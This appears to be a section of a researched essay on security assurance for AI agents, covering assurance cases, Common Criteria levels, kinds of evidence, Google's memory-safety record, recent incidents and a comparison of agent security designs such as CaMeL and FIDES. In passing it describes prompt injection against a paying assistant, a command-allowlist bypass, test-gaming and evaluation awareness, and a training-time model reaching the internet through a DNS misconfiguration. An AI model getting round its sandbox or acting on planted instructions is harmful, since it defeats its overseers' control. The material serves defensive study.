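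This case is strongest for contracts and payments. It is weaker for secrecy, because the computers that run or check a contract need its data in some form. It is also weaker for the behaviour of language models, which would mostly run off the chain. Instructions planted in an email could still cause an agent to send a valid order through a channel it is authorised to use.

### What exists so far

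| Claim | On paper | Implemented | Independent test found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating MeTTa preserves behaviour | Theorem with a proof sketch | Early compiler | No |
| Channel names act as capabilities | Yes, in the rho calculus | Yes, in Rholang | No |
| Types exclude deadlocks, races and leaked funds | For the rho calculus, but not for MeTTa | No checker on the roadmap | No |
| Validators agree despite some dishonest ones | The Alliance calls the method provably safe | On the DevNet, with a full-scale version in progress | No |
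| Each part of the network can choose its own method of agreement | Described | Planned | No |
| Nobody can steal the AI's reasoning controller | Early mathematics | Proposed | No |

The first part, or shard, of the DevNet reaches agreement through a protocol called Correct-by-Construction Casper. In that name, "correct by construction" refers to the protocol, and a proof of the protocol would not cover errors in the software that runs it. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in this kind of surrounding code.

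The last column is based on a web search that found no published audit, penetration test or bug bounty for ASI:Chain. The search did not cover incident reports or the project's code repositories, so it can't show whether anyone has attacked the network or found flaws in it. The roadmap is consistent with this result, listing third-party audits as "Not Started". An earlier ASI Alliance article put audits and penetration tests in the DevNet stage, but the April roadmap moved audits to the first main network, three stages later. Test tokens have no real value, so the delay has probably done users little harm so far. It would matter much more if companies connected real payments before the audits were done.

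## What counts as demonstrated assurance

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a claimed property. A design goal describes only what the designer wants. ASI:Chain has ambitious goals but little assurance, because its audits have not started. A system can also be more secure than anyone has reason to believe. A company's payment service might contain no flaws, but the company has no assurance of that until someone has analysed or attacked the service.

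### An assurance case for the payment rule

An assurance case is a written argument that explains why evidence, such as test results and proofs, supports the claim that a system has a particular property. Writing the argument down lets other people look for flaws in it. Engineers have long used a version that deals with accidents, called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and recommends them to AI developers partly because spelling out an argument helps expose its weaknesses.

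Suppose the company wants to show that the assistant pays only approved accounts. An account is approved once an employee has confirmed it with the supplier by telephone. The attacker can email the company and controls the document service, but does not control the company's machines or staff. The claim follows if the assistant can pay only through the payment service, the service pays only accounts on its stored list, and that list contains only approved accounts. The company also has to show that the code it checked is the code the machine runs.

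| Step | Evidence the company could gather | Finding that would refute the step |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can pay only through the payment service | Records of who holds the bank password, attempts to pay by other routes | A payment that the service did not send |
| The service pays only accounts on its stored list | Proof of the comparison code, tests of the database and bank connection | An order to an unlisted account |
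| **Weakest step:** the stored list contains only approved accounts | Written procedure, log of changes, sample of telephone records | An account that nobody confirmed |
| The machine runs the code that the company checked | Attestation, update records | A measurement that does not match |

The third step is the weakest because it depends on busy people following a procedure. The intruder could write to a clerk instead of the assistant, announce the new account and give a phone number to confirm it. A clerk who called that number would add account 8820 to the list, and the service would then pay it even though all its code worked correctly.

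Suppose the company's confidence in step *i* is *pᵢ*. Its confidence that all the steps hold lies in the range

$$1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\ \le\ P(\text{all steps hold})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

If the confidences in the four steps are 99%, 99.9%, 95% and 99%, the confidence that all four hold is between 92.9% and 95%. Perfecting the proof in the second step would raise only the lower figure, to 93%. Making clerks use a number already on file might raise the third step to 99%, and the range to between 96.9% and 99%. Nobody can measure such confidences precisely, but the calculation shows why more proof is not always the best use of the company's effort.

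A written case provides little assurance if the people writing it take its conclusion for granted. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that they had missed the danger, largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway.

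### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the standard governments use to evaluate security products. The developer writes a security target, which lists the product's security functions, the threats it should resist and assumptions about its surroundings. An accredited laboratory then examines the product against that document. Seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) specify how thorough the examination must be. Evaluators grade attackers from "basic" to "high" by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment their attacks require.

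| Level | What a pass shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | The product behaved as documented in the evaluators' tests | That its internal design is sound |
| EAL2, structurally tested | The developer also tested it and supplied a basic design, and it resisted basic attacks | That tests covered all the security functions |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Testing was more complete, and the developer controlled its working environment | That anyone outside the developer examined the source code |
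| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Evaluators also examined the detailed design and some source code, and the product resisted slightly stronger attacks | That all of the code is sound |
| EAL5, semiformally designed and tested | A more precise notation describes the design, and the product resisted moderate attacks | That the policy is consistent in a mathematical sense |
| EAL6, semiformally verified design and tested | The developer also modelled the policy mathematically, and the product resisted attacks of high potential | That a formal proof covers the design |
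| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | The developer also gave formal arguments that the high-level design meets a formal specification | That the code matches the design |

A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) means closer scrutiny, but the security requirements a product is evaluated against may still be weak. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. Computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out in 2003 that this did not describe computers on the internet. The certificate was accurate, but it covered only much weaker attackers than most customers faced.

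Certification also suits products that change slowly, because a certificate covers a particular version in a particular configuration. An agent may get a new model one week and new tools the next, so a company could more easily have its payment service certified than its assistant. The proofs about the seL4 kernel go further than EAL7 requires, because they connect the specification to the code itself.

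### What each kind of evidence can refute

Evidence supports a claim only if it could have turned out differently. The table compares six kinds of evidence by the claims each could disprove.

| Evidence | A claim it can refute | What may still be true if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Every route in the design passes through a check | The code differs from the design, or reviewers missed a route |
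| Benchmark | These known attacks fail | A different attack works |
| Adaptive attack by outsiders | Attackers who study this defence fail | A more skilled or patient attacker succeeds |
| Independent audit | The organisation runs the system as it describes | Something that the auditors could not examine is wrong |
| Attempted proof about the running code | The code follows its specification | The specification or an assumption is wrong |
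| Field record | Violations do not happen in use | Few attackers have tried, or nobody noticed |

Design review takes little effort and can find an unguarded path before anyone builds it, but it can also miss one. Eykholt and colleagues broke into two commercial agent products that had both gone through stricter development and review than most open-source agents. The developers of one product had recognised that a permitted command, `find`, could start other programs. They banned the option that did so but overlooked a second option with much the same effect.

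A description of a design can be mistaken for evidence about a system, as in Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, calls CaMeL's guarantees deterministic because its interpreter always has a record of where each piece of data came from. Garby and colleagues, however, found ways for the interpreter to lose that record, and even if the design is deterministic, an implementation with such a fault will fail in the same way every time.

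Benchmarks make it possible to compare designs, but they support only a weak conclusion about the rate at which attacks succeed. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the highest success rate *p* compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For AgentDojo's 629 test cases, this limit is about 0.5%. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million tests. Even then, the limit would apply only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker can choose others. Eykholt and colleagues also describe a defence that was unfortunately shaped by a benchmark. Its developers based their list of permitted commands on the ones their agent often used in benchmark runs, so the list reflected usefulness more than safety.

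Testers who adapt their attacks to the defence can refute a much stronger claim, but if they fail to break the defence, the result is hard to interpret. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI cautions that results from adversarial testing depend on the testers' methods, access and resources, and don't measure how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that there is still no standard method for running such tests on many agent security problems.

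An audit depends on what the auditors may examine and publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organisations that will evaluate its models and safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

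A system's field record is convincing only for the conditions under which the system has operated. Eykholt and colleagues report that developers had trusted their cloud servers because the servers had safely hosted other applications. Those applications ran only code their programmers had written, whereas the agent could write and run new code at a stranger's request.

### Can anyone test a claim of security?

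Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no observation can show that a system is secure, although a successful attack can show that it is insecure. An attack that nobody has thought of may still work. Nobody can therefore refute a claim that some precaution is necessary. Refuting "an agent without a gateway is insecure", for example, would require a secure agent without a gateway, and nobody could show that the agent was secure. Five years without a theft would not be enough, since thieves might have chosen other targets.

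Herley concludes that security advice only accumulates, because a new attack can justify adding a precaution but no finding can justify removing one. People then have no sound way to decide which precautions matter most.

A properly stated security claim can be refuted. The claim "System *S* has property *P* against attacker *A*, provided assumptions *T* hold" is false if, in even one run, *A* stays within its stated powers, *T* holds and *P* fails. Whether an attack refutes a claim therefore depends on the attacker specified in the claim. Fabricked used only powers that AMD had allowed for, so it refuted AMD's claim. TEE.fail needed physical access, which AMD's claim excluded, so it refuted only the broader claims that others had made about the same processors.

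This reply works if the assumptions are fixed in advance and somebody can check them. Otherwise a developer can respond to every break-in by adding another assumption, and no break-in could ever disprove the claim. "The administrator configures the system correctly" is a poor assumption because, after a theft, the company can always decide that the configuration was incorrect.

The reply also answers only half of Herley's argument. It supports the claim that a given structure is enough to prevent a violation, but not the claim that only systems with such a structure are safe. Supporters of secure-by-construction design sometimes imply the second claim. The most they can do to support it is compare outcomes, which requires field records for systems with the structure and for a comparison group.

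### The record at Google

The best such record comes from Google and concerns memory errors, which predate AI agents. The Android operating system was written mostly in C and C++, which let a program misuse memory. From about 2019, Google's engineers increasingly wrote new Android code in memory-safe languages, including Rust, while leaving most of the old code alone.

Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google reported the results in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Their absolute number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Much old code was still in use, but Vander Stoep and Rebert explain that people gradually find and fix its flaws, so most flaws are in code that is new or recently changed. They estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities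 per line than new code. If the decline is exponential, the density halves every 1.7 to 2.8 years.

In November 2025, Vander Stoep reported that the share had fallen below 20%. Android then had about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++.

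The comparison is not a controlled experiment. Google also improved its testing and its memory allocator during those years, which would have reduced vulnerabilities in any language. Researchers have had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code than in the Rust, engineers chose which parts to write in Rust, and Google did the counting itself. Chance is less of a concern, because one event is statistically compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, which would still be around 900 times lower than the rate in the older code. The other causes are unlikely to account for all of a difference that large, although the exact ratio means little. The flaw in Linux's Rust version of Binder, recorded a month later, shows that the rate is not zero.

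Google has used a similar approach against injection attacks on websites. Its "safe coding" libraries accept a database command or a piece of a web page only if it has a special type, and only a small amount of reviewed code can create values of that type. A program that pastes a customer's text into a command doesn't compile. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), by Christoph Kern of Google, reports that hundreds of complex web applications built this way averaged less than one reported cross-site scripting flaw a year across all of them. Cross-site scripting is an attack that puts a hostile program into someone else's web page. Google controls its own compilers, libraries and code review, which made the rule much easier to enforce than it would be elsewhere, and the figure leaves out any flaws that nobody found.

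Both results support removing a type of error through the language or the interface, instead of relying on every programmer to avoid it. They apply well to the code around an agent, such as the payment service. They provide little evidence about planted text, because no compiler can distinguish an instruction in an email from a fact.

### Failures outside the boundary

Even if an assurance case is sound, an attacker can bypass the system it describes. In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers had tried for a few days without success before their AI agents got in within 12 hours through flaws in another company's business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic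 confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and some customers' contact details, but not to its source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

According to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent several days on Anthropic's own software before turning to the third-party tools. That is mild evidence for the software's security, though the attempt was short.

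Anthropic had not claimed that those systems were secure by construction, so the intrusion doesn't refute such a claim. But it shows how easily a boundary can leave out something important. The invoice company, for example, might keep its supplier file in rented accounting software. Someone who broke into that software could add account 8820 to the file, and the payment service would accept the account.

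Assumptions about mathematics can also fail. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected, and both companies plan to move their systems to them by mid-2027. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

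The statement does not name the affected algorithms, so readers cannot tell whether they include those used to sign attestation reports or agent cards. It also does not establish whether an attack is practical today. Some descriptions go further than the companies, which mention only weaknesses. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that, according to US officials, both companies had developed software able to break certain encryption standards.

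This complicates the idea that anyone can check a claim of insecurity, since outsiders can't test this one while the methods are secret, and there are good reasons for the secrecy. Anthropic's earlier findings, described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), were easier to examine. They were attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, and neither affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that anyone can confirm the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is a more subtle improvement in speed, and experts would probably need to check the theorem's wording even if a machine had checked the proof.

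An assurance case that depends on cryptography should name each algorithm and explain how to replace it. If the case includes only the claim that "the cryptography is secure," readers can't tell which parts to reopen when somebody publishes an attack.

### Security Level 5

RAND, whose baseline controls were discussed earlier, has also defined five security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft. Level 2 should stop professional but opportunistic attackers, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels do not measure whether an agent resists planted text.

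No AI developer has shown that it meets Security Level 5. Nevo states in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan can provide such protection while making full use of the most advanced AI systems. Defenders would have to deal with unknown software flaws, bribery, extortion, signals leaking from equipment, supply-chain tampering and armed break-ins. Nevo recommends research on formal verification and attestation alongside staff vetting and secure buildings, and expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

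The leading companies appear to fall well short of that level. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record in the same report that neither fully meets level 3. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers.

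### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release.

OpenAI had described what a case should contain in September. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company defines safety cases much as other industries do, but calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the recommended measures:

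- Reviewers clean the training data, and graders penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests.
- Developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further training.
- Teams attack the sandboxes and every service that a model can reach, using partly trained versions of the model.
- Monitors can pause a run automatically, and agents' records go into storage that nobody can alter.

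These guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage of training, not the use of finished models. They list good practices, some of which could supply evidence for a case. No completed case, with a stated claim and test results that outsiders could examine, appears to be public.

A recent incident shows what such a case would have to cover. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. An argument that the model could not reach the internet would have needed to address DNS, with evidence that someone had tested the DNS configuration by attacking it. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from the training system. This is a suitable test,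 but outsiders would need the results to judge how much assurance it provides.

### The designs compared

The table lists the strongest evidence for some of the designs described above, and an assumption that this evidence leaves largely untested. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES also assume an agent's tools have clear meanings. An agent that works through mouse clicks doesn't meet this assumption.

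| Design | Property claimed | Strongest evidence | Main untested assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCHIDEAS | No action avoids the checks, and authority cannot expand | Design argument | A working system can achieve all the properties at once |
| Cedar policies at a gateway | The gateway applies the company's rules correctly | Proofs about a model of the language, with extensive testing of the real program | The rules are right, and no other route reaches the tools |
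| CAPMAS | Delegation never widens an agent's authority | The macaroon's cryptographic construction | The code around each model handles tokens correctly |
| CaMeL | Untrusted data cannot change the plan or reach a forbidden call | No successful attacks on AgentDojo within its attacker model | A company can write and maintain suitable policies |
| FIDES | Data flows obey the policy | Proof of explicit secrecy, and no successful attacks on AgentDojo | Developers label real data correctly |
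| LLMbda | Noninterference, except for what stopping reveals | Machine-checked proof | Real tools have correct labels, and exceptions are sound |
| Multi-CaMeL | Untrusted data cannot change any agent's plan | No successes in 949 attacks on each of five models | It withstands attacks designed for the links between agents |
| Private Cloud Compute | Operators cannot read users' requests | Outside inspection of published software | Nobody tampers with an approved server |
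| seL4 | Programs cannot interfere with or spy on one another | Proofs down to machine code on two processor types | The hardware and the unverified start-up code behave as described |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Virtual machines stay isolated | Proofs about a component in commercial use | The compiler, processor and attached devices behave correctly |
| PocketFlow | The agent uses only permitted files and tools, and stops | Proof that covers any output from the model | Every action passes through the verified interface |
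| ASI:Chain | Types exclude faulty contracts | Published theory for the rho calculus | The theory extends to MeTTa and to the network's software |
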